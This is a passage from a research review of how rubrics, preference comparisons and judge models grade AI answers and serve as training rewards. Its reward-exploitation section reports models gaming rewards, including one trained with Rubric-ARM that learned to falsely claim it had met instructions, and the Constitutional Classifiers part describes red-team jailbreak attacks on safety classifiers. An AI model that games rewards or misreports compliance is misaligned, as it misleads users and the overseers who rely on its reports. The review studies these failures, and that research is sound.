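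Training on preference pairs can also make a rubric a worse description of what a good answer requires. In a final stage of training, Liu and Wang rewarded ReVeR's rubric writer whenever its rubric led the judge to the preferred answer. Average accuracy rose by one point, but the rubrics overlapped less with those written by RubricBench's experts. On instruction-following requests, the F1 score for this overlap fell from 46.3% to 38.1%. General qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as "write entirely in Spanish", because a tie earned no reward. Two answers in Spanish tie on the Spanish rule, but a graded quality can nearly always separate them.

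### How models exploit each reward

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a small error in the reward can become a consistent behavior in the model. Errors in learned scores often involve surface features such as length, formatting and tone. With rubrics, the model may satisfy the wording of the criteria without doing what their author wanted.

Two results above suggest that trained models exploited learned scores. Skywork's gain of 11.3 points on AlpacaEval shrank to 5.3 after an adjustment for length, and the model trained with it became worse at following detailed instructions on FollowBench. The checklists' smaller gain on AlpacaEval also shrank after the adjustment, from 2.7 points to 0.9. In *Chasing the Tail*, adding Gemini's answers to the preference data raised the trained model's win rate from 26.8% to 30.7% but left its HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues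 infer that the reward model had learned superficial features that please a judge. This is plausible, though they didn't identify the features.

Rubrics can fail too. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, presumably because an overview can touch on every item in a checklist. They added a criterion to every checklist requiring a direct response without off-topic material, and gave it the maximum weight. People usually fix rubrics by adding a criterion like this, but they can only do so after noticing the problem.

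Liu and Wang measured a clearer case when they used Rubric-ARM as the reward in GRPO. The figures compare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 52.9% | 62.0% |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 53.1% | 55.6% |
| IFEval | 77.0% | 73.8% |
| MulDimIF (another test of following instructions) | 51.7% | 39.3% |
| IFEval answers that claim to meet the instructions, out of 541 | 1 | 56 |

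The model had learned to claim that it had followed the instructions while following them less often. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose by nine points, so that figure alone would have suggested the training had worked. When the same reward was used only to pick the best and worst of eight sampled answers for DPO, IFEval rose to 80.3%. The model probably had less opportunity to learn to make these false claims when it wasn't generating new answers in response to the reward.

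This case mixes the two kinds of reward, because Rubric-ARM's judge applies written criteria but was trained on preferences and compares two answers side by side. Such a judge can count an answer's claim of compliance, a surface feature, as meeting a criterion. Models trained with ReVeR made this claim in at most two answers, and a program's word count isn't affected by what an answer says about itself.

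A program can still enforce a rule too literally. ReVeR adds up the hard rules that an answer meets and uses its principle scores only to break ties:

score = number of hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

An answer that meets one hard rule and gets 100 on every principle scores 1 + 100/101, or about 1.99. A useless answer that meets two hard rules and gets 0 on every principle scores 2, so it ranks higher. The models that Liu and Wang trained with ReVeR improved on most tests and don't seem to have exploited this, but they might with longer training.

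In *Chasing the Tail*, the model's win rate and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly when it was trained with the original rubrics or with rubrics refined on a single pair of answers. Refining the rubrics on several varied pairs delayed the fall until late in training but didn't prevent it.

If a model writes its own criteria but is rewarded only for naming the preferred answer, it can learn to justify choices based on surface features. For example, if longer answers usually win, it can learn to pick the longer one and cite a criterion such as "covers the topic in depth". Chen and colleagues call this "rationale drift". Their model, RIGHTDIFF, must first list the differences between two answers and separate those that matter from those that don't. Its reward multiplies a term for the correct verdict by a term for how well its stated differences and criteria match evidence from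 checked examples, so a correct verdict supported only by length gets little or no reward.

The larger version of RIGHTDIFF scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a judge, compared with 67.7% for ArmoRM. On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored higher, with 90.4% to RIGHTDIFF's 86.1%. The checked examples also relied on preference pairs, because Chen and colleagues kept only those whose verdict agreed with the original label.

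## Do rubrics or comparisons give more reliable grades?

Comparing two answers is faster than scoring each one with a rubric, and in a direct test with lawyers it put answers in the intended order more often. But the better answers were also longer, and length was associated with much of that advantage. A comparison also doesn't show whether an answer is good enough or why one is better. For judge models, adding a short written criterion improves grading and takes few resources, while examples have usually required more and helped less.

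### Lawyers grading answers in two ways

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers graded answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favour. The tasks came from a private collection compiled by Harvey, a legal AI company. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria. The rubrics add points for substance, structure and style, and deduct points for faults such as invented facts.

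The researchers needed answers of known quality, but defining quality by either grading method would have favoured that method. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompt asked for each answer to be at the same level on all six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions of each answer, so two lawyers rarely saw the same one.

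For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each of the three levels. The lawyer either scored all three answers with the rubric or chose the better answer in each pair, with no ties allowed. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
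| Win rate (share of pairs in the intended order) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation combines all the lawyers' judgments on a task into one ranking of the three levels. It is 1 if that ranking matches the intended order and −1 if the order is reversed. The win rate is based on individual judgments, and guessing would score 50%. The win rates differed by 12.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6.

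### Why the rank correlations are so far apart

With only three levels, a rank correlation moves in large steps. If there are no ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) / 4

Each d is the difference between a level's actual and intended rank. The result can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The average would be 0.9 if the ranking were right for 24 tasks and had one such swap in each of the other six.

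Combining judgments also magnifies small differences in accuracy. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each were right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each were right 54.2% of the time. The actual results were similar, with the combined comparisons putting 91% of pairs of levels in the intended order and the average rubric scores putting 57%.

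The rank correlation is therefore the better guide for a benchmark with many graders. The win rate is more relevant to a firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts, and that lawyer would still pick the draft intended to be worse about a third of the time.

Both figures measure validity, or at least agreement with the intended order. The study provides much less evidence about reliability, because lawyers rarely graded the same answers. Rubric scores overlapped 206 times, with moderate agreement of 0.442. Comparisons overlapped only three times, so Yang and colleagues could check only whether lawyers preferred the same level. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time.

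### How much of the advantage comes from length

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. To find out how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answers and had the model write longer versions of the weaker ones. If an excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the new intermediate answer had about 3,000. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of the new pairs. They had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time when they judged the original versions of these pairs, but preferred it only 43.7% of the time in the new ones.

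If being longer helps an excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, the win rate with length balanced would be the average of the two figures, 57.0%. Length would then be associated with about 66% of the original advantage over guessing, with a confidence interval of about 44% to 94%.

A win rate of 57.0% is not much higher than the rubrics' 54.2%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The follow-up tested only comparisons, and length may have raised rubric scores too, since a longer answer has more room to meet criteria.

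Yang and colleagues reply that a preference for length isn't necessarily a bias, because good legal work often has to cover exceptions and unusual cases. The longer "intermediate" answers may really have become better, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer them and the labels, which record only what the prompt asked for, were wrong. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct. It would help to have lawyers compare answers of equal length and score the same answers with rubrics.

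The most experienced lawyers departed most from the intended order. Those with at least 20 years of practice had a win rate of 55.7% with comparisons and 50.6% with rubrics, while those with four to seven years had win rates of 74.3% and 55.5%. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, but only seven people in the study reported 20 or more years of practice.

### Whether the rubrics suited the test

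Harvey's experts wrote the rubrics to assess legal work in general, not to separate three versions of an answer by the same model. When Yang and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria, the higher-level and lower-level answers received the same points about three-quarters of the time. A criterion for naming the right filing form can't separate three answers that all name it. If the right form is all the client needs, giving all three the same grade may be correct.

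The rubrics also emphasised completeness over the other qualities in the prompt. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% matched one of the prompt's six qualities, and most of these concerned completeness, so nuance and judgment probably counted for less in the scores than in the prompt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that different rubrics might have done better.

The check on the quality levels may have favoured comparisons slightly, because it used comparisons, but not rubrics, to confirm that the levels differed. An experienced lawyer reviewed the method of producing the levels, and GPT-5.4 then compared answers in pairs. It preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good answers to intermediate ones in 67.

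Several other checks didn't change the main result. The win rate for comparisons stayed between 66.1% and 67.5% when any one lawyer was removed. Comparisons also did better on both litigation and transactional work. The researchers also generated answers with mixed qualities, because an answer in real work may be precise but incomplete. Lawyers didn't grade these answers, but GPT-5.4 had a win rate of 58% on them with comparisons and 45% with rubrics, a gap similar to the one on the original answers.

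### Judge models on the same tasks

Eight judge models repeated the lawyers' work, and all of them matched the intended order more often with comparisons. The table gives win rates for five of them.

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
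| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

The high scores for comparisons are hard to interpret because a program that always chose the longer answer would have scored 99.3%. A judge model could therefore beat the lawyers either by recognising better work or by favouring longer work. The length test involved only lawyers.

GPT-5.4 did poorly with rubrics because its total scores barely separated better answers from worse ones. It gave better answers more points for meeting criteria, but it also deducted more points from them for faults.

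| Level | Average points awarded | Average points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Longer answers offer more opportunities to find a fault, which may explain the larger deductions. When Yang and colleagues ignored the deductions, GPT-5.4's rubric scores put 71% of pairs of levels in the intended order, up from about 37% and equal to the result for its comparisons. For this judge, the gap in the combined rankings therefore came from the rubrics' deductions, not from scoring against criteria as such. But if the deductions were for real mistakes, ignoring them would make the grades worse. Ignoring them made little difference to the lawyers' results.

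### Earlier evidence from education

Psychologists and examiners studied this question long before judge models existed. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), L. L. Thurstone observed that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. Alastair Pollitt applied this idea to exams in *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2012). Examiners repeatedly decide which of two pieces of work is better, and a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry turns their decisions into a scale. Pollitt's work is part of the evidence that comparisons can be more reliable than rubrics for marking complex work such as essays.

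Yang and colleagues say that both rubrics and comparisons can produce high agreement between markers, citing works that include Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby's 2007 review, *The Use of Scoring Rubrics*. Rubrics do this by limiting what markers pay attention to, and comparisons by making each decision easier. High agreement doesn't guarantee that the grades are valid under either method.

Comparisons save less time as the number of answers grows. The lawyers had three answers, which form three pairs, so they needed as many comparisons as rubric scores. At their median speeds, the two methods would take about the same time for six answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and comparing them all would take about 86 minutes, while rubric scoring would take about 47. Examiners with hundreds of essays compare only a selection of pairs.

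### Comparing answers and learning from examples

The answers in a comparison don't come with labels, as exemplars do, so the grader must already have some idea of what makes an answer better. These results therefore aren't evidence that examples work better than descriptions.

Two of the posts about Dana illustrate the difference. Moderators might agree that "I know which bus you take and I will break your legs" is worse than "I'll knock your teeth out" without knowing that both posts break the rule. Likewise, the better of two legal memos may still be unfit to send to a client.

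The evidence that people can judge quality without first stating their standards does carry over, and it gives some support to using example cases when criteria are hard to put into words. A comparison can also lead to a verdict if one of the two items already has a label. For example, if the staff have ruled that the remark about Dana's front door is just over the line, moderators can ask whether a new post is more or less threatening. The binding precedents in Case Law Grounding worked similarly and improved accuracy.

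Yang and colleagues suggest that graders could still use a rubric as a guide while comparing answers. This would keep some of the rubric's explanatory value, because a rubric can show a developer which requirements an answer failed, while a preference shows only which answer the grader preferred.

### Biases when judge models compare answers

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) found that distracting features with little bearing on quality influenced judge models more when they compared two answers than when they scored one answer at a time.

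The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) swapped the two answers and checked whether Alibaba's Qwen3 4B kept its verdict. It did so 83.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.3% with it. They also had another model make the worse answer wordier, and consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it.

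Answer order can't affect a judge that sees only one answer, though the judge may still favour long answers. Developers can reduce order effects in comparisons by having the judge compare each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments.

### Criteria, examples and repeated judging

In the same study, Jayarao and colleagues measured how much rubrics and examples help a judge model compare answers in RewardBench, the set of answer pairs from the previous section. Some prompts included seven labelled example pairs, some included a short rubric written for the relevant part of the benchmark, and some included a reference answer from a stronger model. The table shows Qwen3 4B's accuracy, averaged with equal weight on each of the benchmark's four parts.

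| Addition | Average accuracy | Accuracy on safety | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 84.2% | 1.0 times |
| Seven examples | 83.6% | 91.7% | 8.2 times |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 95.3% | 1.3 times |
| Reference answer | 85.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 times |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 87.7% | 1.8 times |

The rubric helped about as much as seven examples and needed less than a sixth of the computation. Reasoning helped most overall, but the rubric did best on safety. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgments depend on a specific policy. Their safety rubrics defined a correct refusal and penalised refusals of harmless requests, details that a model might not work out by reasoning alone.

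For the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, the rubric lowered accuracy on safety from 47.8% to 44.0%, while seven examples raised it to 58.0%. These figures contradict the paper's claim that rubrics were best for safety at every model size. A model this small may be unable to apply written criteria, though even its best score was not far above guessing.

Criteria also helped a much stronger judge that scored answers separately. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026), who works for the evaluation company Composo AI, tested GPT-5.4 on 1,753 requests. Each request had four answers, one of them correct, and the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10. Lail counted the judge as right only if the correct answer scored higher than the other three.

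The added criterion was one sentence for each kind of request. The sentence for mathematics was an instruction to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. Repeated judging meant scoring each answer eight times and averaging the scores.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, judged once | 71.7% | 1.0 times |
| With a criterion, judged once | 74.7% | 1.1 times |
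| Standard prompt, judged eight times | 81.5% | 5.0 times |
| With a criterion, judged eight times | 83.6% | 5.3 times |

Part of the gain from repetition came from breaking ties, which the test counted as errors. When the judge scored each answer eight times, the number of ties fell from 353 to 77. Comparisons avoid ties by forcing a choice. Three rounds gave about 70% of the improvement, so most users may not need eight.

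The cheaper GPT-5.4 mini reached 81.5% with a criterion and eight rounds, at 1.2 times the cost of running the full model once. But using the criteria required knowing in advance whether a request was about safety, mathematics or something else, which a developer may not always know.

Lail also added an already scored answer to the prompt to show the judge how to use the scale. This raised accuracy by about one or two points when the judge scored each answer once, but made almost no difference over eight rounds. Accuracy was 82.6% when such examples were added to the criteria, slightly lower than with the criteria alone. An example from an unrelated category worked as well as one from the same category, so the judge was probably not learning what a good answer to that kind of request looks like.

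This was a weak test of examples because GPT-5.4, the judge, had also produced the scores attached to them. Those scores gave it little new information, which an expert's scores could have provided.

Rao and Callison-Burch attached human-graded examples to individual criteria in Autorubric. Five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at grading university chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of 819 decisions, 54 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. A small model that other researchers had fine-tuned on graded answers reached 86.8%, so training made better use of the available labels.

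The benefit of examples also varied between judges. In a test on chatbot conversations, removing three examples from the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. Accuracy varied far more between judges, from 19.4% to 60.4%.

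### Splitting or rewriting a rubric

Autorubric asks the judge about each criterion separately, so that its opinion on one doesn't influence another. Splitting a rubric in this way doesn't always improve grades. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a rubric to score single answers:

- **Single rubric:** the judge receives the whole rubric in one prompt.
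- **List of items:** the judge answers a yes-or-no question about each item separately.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model divides the rubric into smaller criteria with weights.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **Prompt optimisation:** software searches for better wording and adds examples, using answers that a model has written and graded.

The table shows how far GPT-4.1's grades were from experts' grades on average, as a share of the scoring scale. Lower is better.

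| Method | School essays | Answers to harmful requests | Biology answers | AI agents ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | not tested | not tested |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

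The single rubric was best or nearly best on every task. The report's headline claim, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error, comes from a comparison with weaker models that also received a single rubric, so it mostly reflects the choice of model rather than the method.

Some of the elaborate methods seem to have failed. On answers to harmful requests, four of the five judge models had nearly identical errors of about 0.436 with the rewritten rubric, which suggests that the rewriting had damaged the rubric. Dev and colleagues suspect that prompt optimisation fitted the model-written answers too closely and then worked poorly on real ones.

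Splitting the rubric sometimes helped weaker judges. On the biology answers, which experts had graded against lists of up to 22 items, asking about one item at a time reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.175 to 0.148. These models may have had trouble with long lists that GPT-4.1 could handle in a single prompt.

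## What is lost when descriptions become examples, or examples become descriptions?

Turning a written policy into training examples can lose the policy's exceptions and open questions, and can add accidental patterns. Written criteria derived from examples usually fail to reproduce some of the original judgments. The judgments they miss may reflect unstated skill, bias, or chance, and studies rarely include the tests that would distinguish these.

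### Generating training data from written categories

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic turns a policy into examples on a large scale. Their classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy, which they call a constitution, lists both permitted and prohibited kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry, and the prohibited list includes purifying restricted chemicals. The method has five steps:

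1. A language model with no training in refusing harmful requests writes requests that cover the listed categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removes any refusals that slipped into the data.
3. Automatic tools translate, paraphrase and disguise the texts, which adds variety without changing their meaning.
4. Another model writes further attacks from descriptions of known ways to evade safeguards.
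5. The researchers add a large pool of harmless texts and fine-tune two classifiers, one for users' requests and one for the chatbot's answers.

The answer classifier gives a new score after every token, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

An early version of the classifiers withstood more than an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks by people competing for prizes. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But this version also refused far more requests than later ones. An improved version, for chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% for the chatbot without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. The results from human attackers and the small increase in refusals therefore come from different versions.

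Turning a written policy into training examples keeps one of the policy's main advantages. Staff can cover a new threat by editing the categories, generating new data and retraining, without relabeling old examples by hand.

Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted categories essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests. These categories probably help by making the generating model write harmless examples that closely resemble violations. If the discussion site's policy listed only threats, its harmless examples might be mostly ordinary chat, and a classifier that flagged any mention of violence could do well on them. It would then delete the post reporting Sam's threat to Dana. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open-weight classifier, defines both sides of every boundary before any data is generated. The permitted side includes journalism, victim support and legal discussion.

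Generated examples still can't cover a case that neither the policy's writers nor the generating model anticipated. The rule against threatening harassment has no exception for sincere warnings, so a model working from it might never write the warning to Dana about smoking, or might label it a violation. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes much longer policies, including a harassment policy of over 300 lines. The same document supplies the classifier's prompt, the annotators' guidelines and the test cases. This keeps all three consistent, but an exception missing from the document will probably be missing from the tests too, so a classifier could pass every test and still mislabel the messages that the exception should cover.

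Converting a rule into examples can also hide ambiguity. Anyone who reads the harassment rule can see that "implies" is open to interpretation. A model that generates labelled examples has to assign a label to every post, and the classifier then learns the interpretation of "implies" those labels reflect as if the staff had decided on it.

### Accidental patterns in generated examples

A model that generates training examples may write differently for each label. If its threats are short and its permitted posts are long, a classifier can learn to judge by length. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on classifying Portuguese legal communications, describes several precautions. Before the system writes each invented document, a program chooses the document's facts, such as the type of act and the deadline, and derives the labels from those facts by fixed rules.

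The developers also run two checks on the results:

- They train a simple classifier on surface features alone, such as length or the presence of a phrase. It must not predict the labels better than chance. They plant known patterns to confirm that the check would find one.
- They train another classifier on some of the templates and have it identify the type of legal act in the rest. They rewrite any template that reads like a different act.

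These checks find only the kinds of patterns someone thought to look for. Demonstrations written by another model may differ from a chatbot's own answers in ways that are harder to name.

### Training from a policy without written demonstrations

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, avoid demonstrations altogether. Their method trains a chatbot, not a classifier, and works as follows:

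1. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it.
2. The chatbot answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without.
3. A filter keeps the requests for which the policy changes the chatbot's behaviour most.
4. The chatbot answers these requests again without the policy. At each token, training moves its probabilities towards those of a copy that has the policy in its prompt.

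The filter gives each request a score:

sensitivity = average log-probability of the answer without the policy − average log-probability of the answer with it

Both averages are per token, and the chatbot calculates them without the policy in its prompt. A high score means the chatbot would be unlikely to give the policy-guided answer without the policy.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a general safety policy. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of requests that look dangerous but aren't, and the general score averages tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.

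| Method | Attacks and harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations written from the policy | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model that reads the policy | 7.5% | 82.0% | 43.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

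Demonstrations made the chatbot much safer but lowered its mathematics score by 13 points. A safety policy doesn't require worse mathematics, so the demonstrations must have changed more than the chatbot's compliance with the policy. PolicyAlign avoided this damage, probably because the chatbot trained on its own answers rather than another model's.

A chatbot trained with PolicyAlign also answered more harmless requests than the original chatbot did with the policy in its prompt, even though the trained chatbot learned from a copy of the original that started out with the same prompt. One likely reason is that every training request violated the policy, so the chatbot never learned the copy's needless refusals of harmless requests. But training only on violations also gives the chatbot little chance to learn what the policy permits.

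When Wu and colleagues chose requests at random instead of using the filter, the chatbot resisted 74.1% of the attacks in one test set, compared with 87.6% with the filter. The chatbot trained on demonstrations resisted 86.3% in the main results, so avoiding demonstrations wasn't enough by itself to make the method better.

Most of these tests cover familiar harms, and their developers didn't write them from the policy in the experiment. Their results are evidence that the chatbot became safer, but not that it learned the policy's details. A medical experiment tests this more directly, because the training policy and one of the tests both draw on the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. On a scale from 1 to 5, average harmfulness in that test fell from 1.75 to 1.10.

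### Recovering principles from preferences

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) turns examples into a description by extracting a short list of principles from a set of preference pairs. It then measures how many of the recorded preferences a language model reproduces when it follows the list.

One of their experiments generated several lists of instructions from an artificial dataset. The best and median lists both begin with "Select the response that maintains a positive and helpful tone." The best list then rewards direct and concise answers, while the median list mentions agreement with established historical facts. Different descriptions can evidently fit the same examples, as in the count of possible harassment rules.

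As a proof of concept, Findeis and colleagues ran artificial experiments that tested each list on the same data used to produce it. A high score may therefore show only that the list fits those pairs.

### How Support Vector Rubrics works

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models write poor rubrics because they describe good answers in general. Their method, SVR, instead looks for criteria to distinguish answers that are hard to tell apart. It is named after the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training cases closest to it.

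SVR learned from about 36,600 preference pairs in a public dataset, less 5% that the researchers kept for checking progress. The full procedure is:

1. For each pair, a language model learns which answer people preferred and proposes two to six criteria that this answer meets better than the other one.
2. The system merges near-duplicates into a bank of about 1,000 criteria.
3. A judge model compares the two answers on each criterion and gives a value z. It adds 1 if only the first answer passes or subtracts 1 if only the second does, then adds or subtracts 0.25 depending on which answer is better.
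4. Training fits two sets of numbers. Each criterion gets a general weight, w, which is never negative. A small neural network also reads the request and gives each criterion a relevance, α. Most of these relevances are zero, and they add up to 1.
5. The system discards near-duplicates and any criterion that has a low weight, is rarely relevant and covers few difficult pairs.
6. It finds the difficult pairs, which the criteria rank wrongly or only just correctly.
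7. For each difficult pair, a language model writes a new answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one. The system keeps whichever inferior answer is hardest to tell from the preferred one.
8. A language model proposes more criteria from the difficult pairs and the new answers. The process then returns to step 2, for three rounds in all.

For a new request, the system selects six criteria from the bank before the judge sees any answers. The overall comparison is:

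F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + … + αₖwₖzₖ

Suppose Dana asks what to do about the stranger who knows which bus she takes. Answer A tells her to save his messages, and answer B is warmer but doesn't mention them. The criterion about saving messages has a relevance of 0.6 and a weight of 2, and z is 1.25 because only A passes. The criterion about warmth has a relevance of 0.4 and a weight of 1, and z is −0.25 because both pass but B is warmer. F is then 0.6 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 1 × 0.25 = 1.4, so A wins.

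Training minimises log(1 + e^−F), plus a penalty for choosing similar criteria together. The first term is the usual formula for preference-trained reward models, with F in place of the difference between two learned scores. An F of 1.4 corresponds to an 80% chance that people prefer A. SVR is therefore trained to predict which response people prefer, as an ordinary reward model is, but it can use only evidence captured by written criteria.

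### What the criteria in Support Vector Rubrics captured

The table compares SVR with other ways of using the same judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and with a recent Skywork reward model. RubricBench is the set of deliberately difficult pairs with rubrics written by experts. The last column averages twelve scores from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

| Method | RubricBench | General tests |
|---|---|---|
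| Judge without criteria | 55.2% | 87.0% |
| Judge with criteria it wrote itself | 59.0% | 78.5% |
| Judge with SVR's criteria | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Judge with experts' criteria | 83.1% | not tested |
| Skywork reward model | 61.0% | 90.3% |

On the difficult pairs, SVR nearly matched the experts without anyone writing a rubric for each request. On the general tests, it scored only 0.2 points higher than the judge alone, and lower than Skywork.

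Much of SVR's success on RubricBench came from how it weighted its criteria rather than how it worded them. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weight, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. When they used only the top criterion for each request, accuracy was still 81.5%. A team that copied the six criteria into a handbook without their weights might lose most of the benefit.

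The published counts also make it less clear why SVR worked. On RubricBench, SVR used criteria that the researchers classed as being about code only 32 times, and safety criteria 14,603 times, yet its accuracy on code was 83.4%. Either the counts are wrong or criteria about other subjects decided most of the coding questions.

SVR was weakest on safety, scoring 82.8% on that part of RewardBench, while the same judge scored 91.4% without criteria. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concerned safety, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of refusals in the preference data. The criteria seem to have displaced better judgments the model would have made without them.

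### CDRRM and Rubric-ARM

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also derives criteria from the differences between two answers. A language model assesses each answer on the qualities relevant to the request and must quote the passages that support its assessment. A larger model then writes a short rubric that explains the recorded preference. The researchers keep the rubric only if a judge using it chooses the preferred answer. They train a smaller model on 3,000 of these cases to write rubrics for new pairs.

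This smaller model reads both answers before it writes the rubric. In one case, the better of two executive summaries was short and complete, while the other stopped mid-sentence. The rubric's first rule was that a summary must not be cut off mid-sentence. The rule is sensible, but hardly anyone would have thought to write it in advance. A rubric like this explains one comparison well but may not describe what people want from other answers.

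Rubric-ARM writes its rubric from the request alone. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first uses synthetic examples to teach one model to write rubrics and another, the judge, to apply them. It then trains them in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns. The judge is rewarded for choosing the preferred answer and for addressing every criterion, and the writer is rewarded if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer. Training the writer before the judge in each round lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%, probably because a weak judge gives the writer unreliable feedback.

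The table shows how the learned criteria affected accuracy on separate tests. The tests differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Tests | With learned criteria | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVR | RubricBench | 82.8% | 55.2%, the same judge without criteria |
| CDRRM, with an untrained judge | RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB | 85.8% | 76.4%, a judge without criteria |
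| Rubric-ARM | Ten test sets | 74.8% | 58.9%, the same base model writing and applying rubrics without training |

None of these comparisons measures what the conversion lost. To measure that, the researchers would have to train an ordinary reward model on the same pairs and compare it with the rubric. CDRRM's judge without criteria probably doesn't provide this comparison. Liu and colleagues describe it as plain Qwen3-8B without rubrics, which suggests that it wasn't trained on the pairs, although they also write that the variants had identical training.

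Kawabata and Sugawara compared their rubric judge with another judge trained on the same pairs, and the rubric judge was more accurate. But some of what the rubric judge learned from the pairs may be in its parameters and not in the wording of its rubrics.

Giving the criteria to a different judge helps to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the judge's training. CDRRM's rubrics worked almost as well with an untrained judge (85.8%) as with a trained one (87.0%), so nearly all the benefit came from the text. Five judges averaged 80.6% with SVR's criteria and 57.4% without them. But when Sun and colleagues gave Rubric-ARM's rubrics to GPT-OSS-120B, its accuracy on RubricBench was 52.0%, compared with 55.2% without them. Rubric-ARM's rubrics may depend heavily on the judge that trained with them, although this was a rival team's test on an unusually difficult set.

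### Why criteria fail to reproduce some preferences

Rubric-ARM matched 69.8% of the preferences in HelpSteer3, a set of human judgments, and 63.2% in a test of writing quality on which guessing would score about 50%. The remaining preferences may depend on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but can't put into words, but there are several other possible explanations.

Some recorded preferences are noise. Suppose two annotators share the same standards but each sometimes picks the wrong answer, independently and equally often. If p is the chance that an annotator's choice matches those standards, the two will agree with this probability:

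agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

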